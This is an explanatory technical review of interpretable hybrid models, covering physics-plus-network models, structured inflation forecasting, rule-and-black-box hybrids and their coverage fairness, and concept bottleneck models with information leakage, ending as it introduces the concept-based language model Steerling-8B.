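| Full equation + plain network | −7.60 | 4.65% | 35.5 |
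| Full equation + APHYNITY | −8.31 | 0.39% | 8.5 |

The frictionless equation did badly alone, partly because training distorted its period to imitate the effect of friction. Adding either kind of network fixed most of this, and APHYNITY's advantage over the plain network was well within the variation between runs. The method mattered more when the equation was already complete. In that case, the plain network learned part of the motion that the equation could already describe and made the parameters ten times less accurate, while APHYNITY barely changed them.

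A simulation of two substances that spread and react gave a more extreme result. Combining the complete equation with a plain network produced a forecast error of −8.04, far better than the best purely learned model's −4.60, but the parameters were wrong by 25.4% on average. Good forecasts therefore don't show that the equation's parameters are right. APHYNITY reduced the parameter error to 0.096%.

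For waves that lose energy, an equation that omitted the loss gave a wave speed that was off by 10.4%. Adding a neural network to the equation with APHYNITY reduced that error to 0.31% and lowered the forecast error, measured on a log scale, from 0.51 to −4.64.

The smallest network doesn't always match the missing physics. If the missing force is correlated with a term in the equation across the training data, the fitted equation accounts for part of that force, as the line did when its slope rose from 2 to 3. Friction in a pendulum is easier to separate from the equation because it depends on speed, which is only weakly correlated with the angle over many full swings. The uniqueness theorem also applies to the exact minimum, which training only approximates.

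### Economic structure at the Bank of England

Central banks have to explain their inflation forecasts as well as make them. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, 2025), a Bank of England staff working paper, surveys models that impose economic theory on a learned forecast. These are additive models in which each function takes a block of related inputs, such as measures of economic activity or energy prices, instead of a single input. Only the adding of the functions is fixed in advance, so there is less to read than in a regression equation, but readers still have to ask which part explains what.

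*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) is the survey's neural example. The Phillips curve relates inflation to expected inflation and the output gap, which is how far demand exceeds what the economy can supply. Goulet Coulombe's network has more than 2 million parameters, but its forecast is a sum of contributions from long-run expectations, short-run expectations, economic activity and commodity prices.

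The activity contribution is a coefficient multiplied by the output gap, and neither can be observed. A contribution of 1 percentage point could be a gap of 2 times a coefficient of 0.5, or a gap of 4 times a coefficient of 0.25. Goulet Coulombe separates them by assuming that the coefficient depends only on the date and the gap only on the economic data, so the estimated gap is only as believable as that assumption.

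Blocks may also fail to separate causes. Bank Underground's *Boosted inflation* (2025), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, notes that demand and supply can jointly determine the link between activity and inflation. The model behind the article, from *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025), includes the activity indicators in both a demand block and a supply block, with opposite monotonicity constraints. In the demand block, higher activity can only raise predicted inflation, and in the supply block it can only lower it. Without these constraints, the model missed the downward pressure from weak demand during the 2008 financial crisis.

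This model uses boosted trees instead of a neural network. Buckmann and colleagues trained it on 54 monthly indicators and tested its forecasts of UK consumer price inflation from 2000 to 2024, retraining it every three months on the data up to that point. The table compares it with boosted trees that had the same kind of data but no blocks or constraints. Each figure is a model's typical error divided by the typical error of a simple forecast based on the last two inflation values, so lower is better.

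| Months ahead | Structured, 2000–2019 | Unstructured, 2000–2019 | Structured, 2020–2024 | Unstructured, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Over the whole period, the two models were within 0.02 of each other at all three horizons. Buckmann and Potjagailo take such results as a sign that structure need not reduce accuracy, which is fair for the average. But the structured model was less accurate in the two calmer decades and offset this by being more accurate in five years dominated by a single surge in inflation. Its designers chose the blocks and indicators after that surge, which may have helped. The test also didn't account for publication delays and later data revisions, which real forecasters can't ignore.

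When Buckmann and colleagues changed the order in which they trained the blocks, the overall prediction stayed broadly the same, but blocks trained earlier accounted for a larger share of it. Supply remained the main explanation for the recent surge in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than any exact number of percentage points attributed to supply.

### How much the network contributes

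Once the split between the equation and the network is unique, people can check each term of the equation against what they know. The network's output still comes without an explanation, so anyone relying on the equation also needs to know how large that output usually is.

Projection makes this easy to measure because it leaves the two parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. In the three-point example, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8 for the line and 2/3 for the network, so the network accounts for 1/13 of the variation, or about 8%. Before projection, such shares are meaningless. With the line −5x, the same sums are 50 for the line and 98.7 for the network, but only 8.7 for the predictions, because the two parts mostly cancel out.

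Yin and colleagues report the size of the network's contribution and treat it as a sign of how incomplete the equation is. The units of this size depend on the problem, so the pendulum's 132 can't be compared with the 71 for the wave equation that leaves out energy loss. Dividing by the size of the whole rate of change would give the network's share, which could be compared across problems.

The network can have a large effect on one case even if its average share is small. At x = 0, the line predicts 2/3 and the network subtracts all of it. If this were someone's loan or medical risk score, the equation alone would misrepresent their result. Developers should report the network's contribution to each prediction along with its average share.

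## Rules for some cases and a black box for the rest

When a model adds a network's output to an equation, every prediction has an unexplained part. Another kind of hybrid sends each case either to a short list of rules or to a black box. People whose cases fall under the rules can see exactly why they got their prediction, and everyone else gets no explanation.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained a model of this kind on the COMPAS data to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. It checks three rules in order:

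- no prior offences and aged 30 or over: predict no
- more than five prior offences and aged 24 to 30: predict yes
- one to three prior offences and aged 30 or over: predict no.

The rules cover 42.7% of the people in the test data, and a random forest classifies the rest. The whole model is right 68.1% of the time.

### How coverage affects accuracy

Coverage, C, is the share of cases that the rules decide. Papers on these models call it transparency. The overall accuracy is a weighted average:

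accuracy = C × (rules' accuracy on their cases) + (1 − C) × (black box's accuracy on its cases)

Suppose 60% of cases go to rules that are right 90% of the time, and the rest go to a black box that is right 80% of the time. The hybrid's overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%. The rules may score higher than the black box only because their cases are easier. If the black box would score 91% on the cases that the rules cover, using it for everything would give 0.6 × 91% + 0.4 × 80% = 86.6%. The hybrid would then be 0.6 points less accurate, which is the one-point difference on the covered cases multiplied by 0.6. If the rules scored 92% instead, the hybrid would reach 87.2% and beat the black box.

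### Replacing part of a finished black box

Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a trained black box and look for cases that a simpler model can take over. Their method needs only the black box's predictions on the training data, so it also works with a proprietary model. It minimises

error + α₁ × complexity − α₂ × coverage

where error is the whole hybrid's error rate. In the rule version, complexity is the total number of conditions in the rules. With α₁ = 0.01 and α₂ = 0.1, a rule with two conditions adds 0.02 to the objective, and covering another 30% of cases subtracts 0.03. Adding the rule is then worthwhile if it raises the error rate by less than one percentage point.

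The hybrid checks a set of rules that predict "yes", then a set that predict "no", and uses the black box if none applies. Training begins with no rules. At each step, the program picks accuracy, simplicity or coverage at random and adds or removes a rule to improve it. It sometimes accepts a change that worsens the objective, which helps it escape poor solutions, but does so less often as the search goes on.

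The linear version computes a weighted sum of the inputs and compares it with two thresholds. It predicts "yes" above the upper threshold and "no" below the lower one, and passes everything in between to the black box. Training penalises the gap between the thresholds, because a narrower gap means higher coverage. The objective is convex, so standard gradient methods can find its minimum. On census data, training the linear version took about one minute, while training the rules took 11. However, the linear models generally needed more terms than the rule sets had conditions.

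Wang and Lin tested both versions on four public datasets. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a young person exposed to violence would become delinquent, whether a driver would accept a coupon, and whether New York police would frisk someone they had stopped.

| Dataset (rows) | Best black box | Best tree or rule model | What happens as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
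| Census income (48,842) | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost no loss below 50% coverage |
| Delinquency (4,023) | 90.4% | 88.6% | Slight gain up to 80%, then a rapid fall |
| Coupons (2,017) | 77.4% | 67.8% | Steady fall |
| Stop and frisk (80,755) | 70.2% | 67.9% | Steady fall |

In one hybrid model of census data, two rules classified 71.6% of people and AdaBoost, which combines many simple models, classified the rest. The hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, against 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. But an ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0%, and it classified everyone without a black box. The hybrid's only advantage over the tree was its shorter readable part. A hybrid is easier to justify on the coupon data, where the best tree was almost 10 percentage points less accurate than the best black box.

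Wang and Lin had the same problem when predicting the risk of cardiovascular disease for 12,907 patients. Some of their hybrids ranked patients less accurately than a weighted sum of 19 inputs, which is readable for every patient. They conclude that anyone who finds such a sum acceptable should rule out those hybrids.

### Setting the coverage and proving the rules optimal

A designer using Wang and Lin's rule method can't choose the coverage directly. Raising α₂ encourages higher coverage, but the search is random, so identical settings can give very different results. When Ferry and colleagues varied α₂ on the census data, coverage jumped from zero to about 50%.

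In 2020, Pan and colleagues had tried to give designers more choice with companion rule lists, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as an early form of these hybrids. The black box can take over after any rule in the list, so one training run produces several hybrids with increasing coverage. The available coverage levels still varied between runs. In half of the runs on COMPAS, a designer who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%.

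Ferry and colleagues made minimum coverage a strict requirement in HybridCORELS. Their method extends CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list by ruling out large groups of lists at once. Suppose a list's first two rules misclassify 15% of all training cases, and another 4% are unavoidable errors because people with identical inputs had different outcomes. If each rule adds a penalty of 0.01, any longer list that starts with these two rules has at least three rules and must score at least 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.22. Lower scores are better, so if the algorithm has already found a list that scores 0.20, it can discard all of those longer lists without checking them.

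When the search finishes, the program has proved that no other permitted list scores better on the training data. The proof covers only lists built from a fixed set of candidate rules, 230 for COMPAS and 300 for each of the other two datasets. What it proves also depends on the order of training.

One version starts with a trained black box. Its errors on the training cases are already known, so the program can choose rules that correct them. The certificate means that the rules are the best possible for that particular black box, given the required coverage and the penalty for length.

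In the other version, the rules are learned first, on the assumption that the black box trained afterwards will make only unavoidable errors. The certificate covers the complete model only if that assumption holds. The advantage is that the black box can specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. Its training multiplies the weight of each of these cases by e^α, which is about 2.7 for α = 1 and 7.4 for α = 2. Specialisation raised AdaBoost's accuracy on these cases by up to 2.3 points. In some tests where the rules covered nearly everything, too much specialisation caused overfitting because few cases were left to learn from.

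In tests of this rules-first version, coverage on new data was very close to coverage in training.

### Why a hybrid can beat both of its parts

A hybrid can be more accurate than either component alone if each is better on its own share of the cases. Ferry and colleagues show why simple rules can beat a flexible black box on some cases, using a map of 36 squares that each need a "yes" or "no". A model that can learn any pattern can represent 2³⁶ functions. If the 16 squares in the middle consist of four blocks with one answer each, a hybrid that treats them as blocks can represent only 2⁴ × 2²⁰ = 2²⁴ functions, and one of them is still correct.

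A smaller set of functions can lower the estimation error. By a standard bound, the probability that a function with an error above ε fits all M training examples is at most |H|e^(−εM), where |H| is the number of functions. To keep this probability below 5% for errors above 10%, the flexible model needs 280 examples and the hybrid needs 197. The four blocks alone can't describe the outer squares.

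Ferry and colleagues also derive a bound that depends on coverage. If m of the M training cases fall under the simple model, the probability of an error above ε is at most

|H_c|e^(−ε(M−m)) + |H_s|e^(−εm)

where H_c is the set of complex functions and H_s the set of simple ones. Raising m leaves fewer examples for the black box, and lowering it leaves fewer for the rules. The sum is therefore smallest at some intermediate coverage, which rises with more data and falls with a more complex black box.

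This result assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that the designer knows in advance which cases the rules should handle. The formula also doesn't prove that a hybrid beats the black box alone. If the black box can fit the data perfectly, its bound is |H_c|e^(−εM), which is smaller than the first term. Ferry and colleagues warn that the exact values have little practical meaning and that designers have to find the best coverage by experiment.

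In the experiments on COMPAS, the model with three rules was more accurate than the random forest alone, and rules-first hybrids consistently beat the black box at intermediate coverage. On the census data and on employment records for about 203,000 Texans, HybridCORELS covered about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. Above about 85% coverage on the employment data, the rules-first version did worse than the older methods.

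The certificate added little accuracy. In one comparison on the employment data, the rules-first version was right 74.0% of the time with 70.1% coverage, while a companion rule list was right 73.7% of the time with 75.8% coverage. In practice, HybridCORELS is useful mainly because it lets users control coverage.

### Deferral trees and learned gates

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule list with a sequence of small decision trees. Each leaf either makes a prediction or defers the case to the next tree, and the last tree can defer to a black box. After each stage, the program retrains the black box and fits the next tree, giving deferred cases full weight and other cases less weight the further they are from the deferred region. Keeping some weight on nearby cases reduces overfitting.

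The table shows the six datasets, out of 17 reported in detail, on which a single readable tree was more than two points less accurate than XGBoost. The hybrid could defer at most 25% of test cases to XGBoost.

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Magic | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
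| Spambase | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

The hybrid closed most of the gap on five of the six datasets. Across all 25 datasets in the study, it came within two points of XGBoost while deferring no more than about 40% of cases. HybridCORELS and the other earlier hybrids had to defer most cases to get that close. But on the other 11 of the 17 datasets, a single tree was already within two points, so a developer who could accept that loss wouldn't need a black box.

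Other recent designs choose the model separately from the rules. In *MoRE-LLM* (2025), a learned gate decides whether each case goes to a black box or to rules that a language model has helped to adapt. Training adjusts the gate and the black box together, so that the rules handle as many cases as possible without reducing performance. This is a step towards training both parts of a hybrid at once, which Quesada, del Jesus and González, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had found no method for by late 2024. But a learned gate may hide why a case went to the rules, which people can see with a rule list.

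*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) reverses the usual arrangement by using the black box when its confidence is above 0.6 and rules otherwise. People about whom the black box is unsure get reasons for their predictions, but probably few others do. With two possible answers, confidence is always at least 0.5, so the rules apply only when it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

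### Who goes without an explanation

Even when the simple model handles most cases, the most difficult ones may go unexplained. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the simple model's on the cases it handles. When this happens, the people most likely to get a wrong prediction can't check the reasoning behind it.

Cases outside the rules have no built-in explanation, though a black box used alone would leave every case without one. Ferry and colleagues add that experts could certify the rules once and then concentrate on reviewing the remaining decisions, which takes less work as the rules cover more cases. Wang and Lin suggest post-hoc explanations for the remaining cases, but these may not reflect how the black box reached its decisions, which is the problem the rules were meant to avoid. Heile and colleagues' method can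 also replace the final black box with a readable model, such as an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Every case then has an explanation, though the predictions might be less accurate.

Coverage also weights every case equally. In the two-rule census model, both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from AdaBoost. If a lender's rules approved 70% of applicants and a black box decided the rest, coverage would be 70%, but no refused applicant would know why they were refused. US lenders must give specific reasons to the people they refuse, and high overall coverage would not help them do that. A designer could give more weight to covering high-stakes cases, or measure coverage separately among people with unfavourable outcomes.

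The rules in a hybrid can also cover some groups more than others. All three rules in the COMPAS example require a minimum age, so the random forest classifies everyone under 24. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues measured this gap in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) by subtracting the coverage of the least covered group from that of the most covered. If the rules cover 80% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 0.3.

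They tested four methods on COMPAS, census and employment data, with groups defined by age, gender and race. To check whether the gaps were specific to one model, they retrained each setting on 1,000 random resamples of the training data and kept the versions that were about equally accurate. In several cases the gap in coverage was close to 1, which means that one group almost always got readable decisions and another almost never did. With Wang and Lin's rule method on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other groups. Gaps tended to be largest when total coverage was between 25% and 75%, where each part of the hybrid decides at least a quarter of the cases.

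Group gaps were fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list with a gap above 0.05 on the training data. On COMPAS, this greatly reduced the gaps on new data, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. In some settings it also made the predictions fairer. Among models with the highest coverage, the share of reoffenders correctly identified differed between men and women by about 0.25 when the limit was 0.25, and by about 0.18 when it was 0.05.

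The constraint did not make individual treatment less arbitrary. Jabbar Zare and colleagues score arbitrariness as 1 − 2|F − ½|, where F is the share of equally accurate models whose rules cover a given person. A person covered by 90 of 100 such models scores 0.2, and one covered by 50 scores 1. Many people had high scores at intermediate coverage, with or without the constraint. Whether they would get an explanation depended largely on which of the equally accurate models the developer trained.

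## An image classifier that predicts through named concepts

A rule such as "more than five prior offences" needs an input that people can name, but a photograph consists only of a few hundred thousand numbers for brightness and colour. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to first predict nameable properties of an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then use those properties alone to predict the label.

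### Concepts first, then the label

The model consists of two functions:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

g is a large network that turns the image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f is a much smaller function that turns the scores into a predicted label ŷ. Since f never receives the image, the concept layer seems to be a bottleneck through which all information must pass. g stays opaque, so nobody can read how it decides that a wing is black.

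Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary image network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss term that penalizes wrong concept predictions. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays. The 10 concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists use to assign the grade. The other task was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels contained many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. The attributes therefore determine the species exactly, which makes this task unusually favourable to concept models.

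In the bird model, f computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. In the knee model, f is a small three-layer network, so even the second half of that model is hard to interpret.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, and connects the two only afterwards. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

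label loss + λ × concept loss

When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, the label can influence what the concept scores contain.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
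| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept errors for the ordinary network come from weighted sums of its units, fitted after training to recover each concept.

In the knee task, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, and a sequentially trained model with about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network with all of it. In the bird task, the concept layer reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other methods.

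Concepts can also reduce the errors that misleading backgrounds cause. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so the concept network was trained on black wings, for example, against many backgrounds.

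### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the second function for knees were

grade = 0.3 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

and the network scored an X-ray as 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The predicted grade would be 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, and the prediction drops to 0.9.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification improved greatly only after several groups of related attributes were corrected. Independently trained models benefited most, because their f had been trained on true concepts. However, one joint model with a low weight on the concept loss became slightly worse when all its concepts were corrected.

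These results assume an expert who never makes mistakes. A correction changes only the model's input and does not show what causes the outcome. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not cure it.

### How a concept score can hold the label

Concept scores are usually soft, meaning that they can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has one concept, black wings, and gives four equally common species these scores:

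| Species | Black wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 |
| C | No | 0.3 |
| D | No | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network correctly classifies every bird's wings as black or not black. A classifier given only that label could identify the species at most half of the time, but one given the score can identify all four. The extra information in the score is leakage. It makes the explanation "species A, because the wings are black" wrong, since B has black wings too. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If someone confirms that a bird of species B has black wings by setting the score to 1, the model changes its correct answer to A.

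Joint training encourages leakage because leakage can lower the label loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training doesn't prevent it. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. A classifier trained on the two soft scores was still right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image resembles a four, so it contains some information about the shape of every digit.

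In a second test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two numbers have the same sign, they determine the label. When their signs differ, the label depends on the third number, and the two concepts predict it no better than chance. The best possible AUC from the true concepts is therefore 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have included information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not reliably remove that information from the two scores.

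Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with soft scores but about 50% with rounded ones on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

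*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025; presented at a 2026 conference) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing prevents the unit from containing other information too. In principle, one unit could encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

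Leakage was measured by predicting properties that were not on the concept list, first from the true concepts alone and then with the model's units added. In images of a robot arm holding objects, adding the units of a standard concept model removed 28% of the remaining uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, compared with 35% for an ordinary network. It also removed 7% of the uncertainty about the arm's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. For bird photographs, the figure was only 3.8%, the same as for an ordinary network.

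Their repair adds a penalty that pulls every unit towards a fixed value, 3 if its concept is true and −3 if it is false. A unit that equals 3 for every bird with black wings carries no information about how those birds differ. The strongest penalty removed all measured leakage from the robot-arm model but cut the model's accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%, so most of that accuracy had come from information outside the concepts. For birds, the strongest penalty cut accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while a milder one did not reduce accuracy but removed less leakage.

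The argument holds for soft scores, but "never" is too strong. An independently trained model with rounded scores does have a bottleneck, because its second function receives only zeros and ones.

Some newer models have a more basic fault. To avoid hand labelling, they take concept names from a language model and scores from a model that matches images with text. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that the step from image features to concept scores and the step from scores to classes are often both plain weighted sums. With no activation function between them, they collapse into one. If there are enough independent concepts, training can make the second step undo the first, so the concepts no longer matter. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from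 Roman law.

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU layer inside the concept network, which stops the two steps from merging. The layer doesn't rule out leakage in general, because the networks in the odd-and-even test also had ReLU layers and still leaked.

### What an incomplete concept list costs

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy when the concept list leaves out something the task needs. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured this loss in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) by cutting the number of concepts from 112 to 22 for the birds and from 85 to 9 for a set of 50 animal classes. The table gives the share of correct labels.

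| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Rounded concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Concepts and residual units | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Weighted sum of true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The strict model matched the ordinary network when the concept lists were complete, but lost more than 20 points on both tasks when they were short. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the ordinary network's accuracy differs by almost four points between the two bird columns even though it uses no concepts.

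The simplest way to restore accuracy is to add a side channel of unlabelled units, but this can make corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues found in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) that correcting concepts in such models barely changed their accuracy, because f could rely on the unlabelled units instead.

They proposed concept embeddings, which replace each score with a list of numbers. For each concept, the network computes one list for the case that the concept is true, v⁺, and another for the case that it is false, v⁻. It then mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is true:

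v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

If the network gives white wings a probability of 0.1, an expert who knows that the wings are white can set p to 1, and the model then uses only v⁺. During training, the program makes such corrections for a random quarter of the concepts so that f learns to respond to them. The resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and corrections made them much more accurate.

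However, the network computes v⁺ from the image, so v⁺ can hold much more than information about its concept. Among birds with white wings, those of the same species had similar lists. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a richer meaning, but it is also leakage, as in the four-species example. In Almudévar and colleagues' robot-arm test, concept embeddings revealed more about the arm's horizontal position than an ordinary network did (43% against 35%).

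### How much the side channel decides

As with an equation and a network added together, ordinary training has no reason to prefer one division of the work over another. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure the division by making each prediction twice, once normally and once with the side channel set to something that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average behaviour over the training data. Their score is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree. With 1,000 test images, the measured share should be within about 4 points of the true one, at 95% confidence. (Debot and Marra give 2 points, but by their own formula that takes about 4,600 images.)

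Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even at adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. They tested it on a model that uses a weighted sum to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is young. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights, which had mostly been on unlabelled units, moved to concepts such as grey hair.

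On the digit task, models with a weighted sum could be accurate only by relying on the side channel. A weighted sum can't represent, for example, "exactly one of these two concepts is true". A side channel can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which the sum then adds. Making the second function easier to interpret can therefore make a model rely more on the side channel's uninterpretable units.

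The score covers only the side channel. Debot and Marra assume that developers have dealt with leakage in the concept units, so a model like the one with four species would get a perfect score.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Complete concept lists are rare, and few people will use a model that gives up 20 points of accuracy. Leakage is benign, on this view, if it meets two conditions:

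I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

I(A; B | D) is the information that B adds about A when D is already known. Y is the label, X is the image and C is the true concepts. The model's representation of concept i has two parts: C̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged. R is all the Rᵢ together, Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representations of the concepts other than i, and C₋ᵢ is their true values.

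The first condition, sufficiency, is that the extra information supplies everything about the label that the concept list leaves out. The second, localisation, requires everything concept i contributes to the label to be in the part that a correction replaces. The leak in the four-species example is harmful because the correction overwrites it. If a separate unit distinguished A from B, correcting the wing score would not erase that distinction.

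To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that measures the label error after all concepts have been replaced by their true values. On the bird task with 22 concepts, a model trained this way with 500 unlabelled units was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first model's accuracy rose as more of its concepts were corrected. On average, the two models had 4.3 of their five largest weights for a species in common, compared with 2.0 when the extra loss term was left out. Two models without a side channel that differed only in their random start had 4.5 in common.

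This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts sensibly and respond to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand its predictions. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the gain of 26 points shows that information beyond the concept labels decides many cases. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concepts cannot fully explain any model's predictions when the list is incomplete. But if a model uses only a weighted sum of rounded concepts, those concepts completely explain each prediction, even if many of the predictions are wrong.

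He also concedes that corrections have no effect on some leaky models unless developers train the models to use them, and that leakage can make corrections less reliable when new images differ from the training images.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

Few users will check every concept, and correcting only some mistakes can make the prediction worse. In the knee formula, suppose the true values are 2 for narrowing and 0 for spurs, which gives a grade of 1.5. The network scores both as 1 and predicts 1.4, which is close to the correct grade because the two mistakes nearly cancel out. Correcting only the spurs score lowers the prediction to 0.9.

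A side channel can create the same problem by compensating for errors in the concept scores. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent this problem. Correcting a model's concepts can increase its error by any amount, even if the model satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency.

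Verghese and colleagues tested how corrections affect the loss on bird photographs, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss term from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at least once. They added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. The penalty reduced that share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy. The remaining increases are small on average but could be larger for individual birds.

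Marcou and colleagues' residual model, also from October 2026, updates the unlabelled units when someone corrects a concept. It learns how far each unlabelled unit tends to vary with each concept score. For one concept and one unlabelled unit, the update is

change in unlabelled unit = (covariance ÷ variance of concept score) × change in concept score

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept score by 3 raises the unlabelled unit by 1.5. On the bird task with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%, more than the 84.9% achievable from the true concepts alone. But with 500 unlabelled units and no loss term for corrected concepts, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged even with this update.

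Simulations support the claim that people can improve predictions by correcting concepts, provided that training prepares the model for corrections. These simulations use the datasets' own labels, so the benefit is probably smaller with real experts, who make mistakes and check only a few concepts. A unit that predicts its named concept perfectly can also carry information about the class label, so its name may not fully describe what it represents. A successful correction doesn't rule this out.

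## Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 33,732 labelled concepts and three times as many unlabelled ones, which it developed during training. It needs far more than the 112 concepts that are enough for a model that identifies birds, because it writes about subjects as different as law, football and computer code. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues described it in full in August. A concept layer near the end of the network rewrites each hidden state as a sum of concepts, which splits every logit into contributions from individual concepts.

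Earlier language models of this kind were smaller or covered less. In 2025, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to choose concepts for single tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models (2023) give each token several readable "sense" vectors instead of named concepts. PRISM (2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

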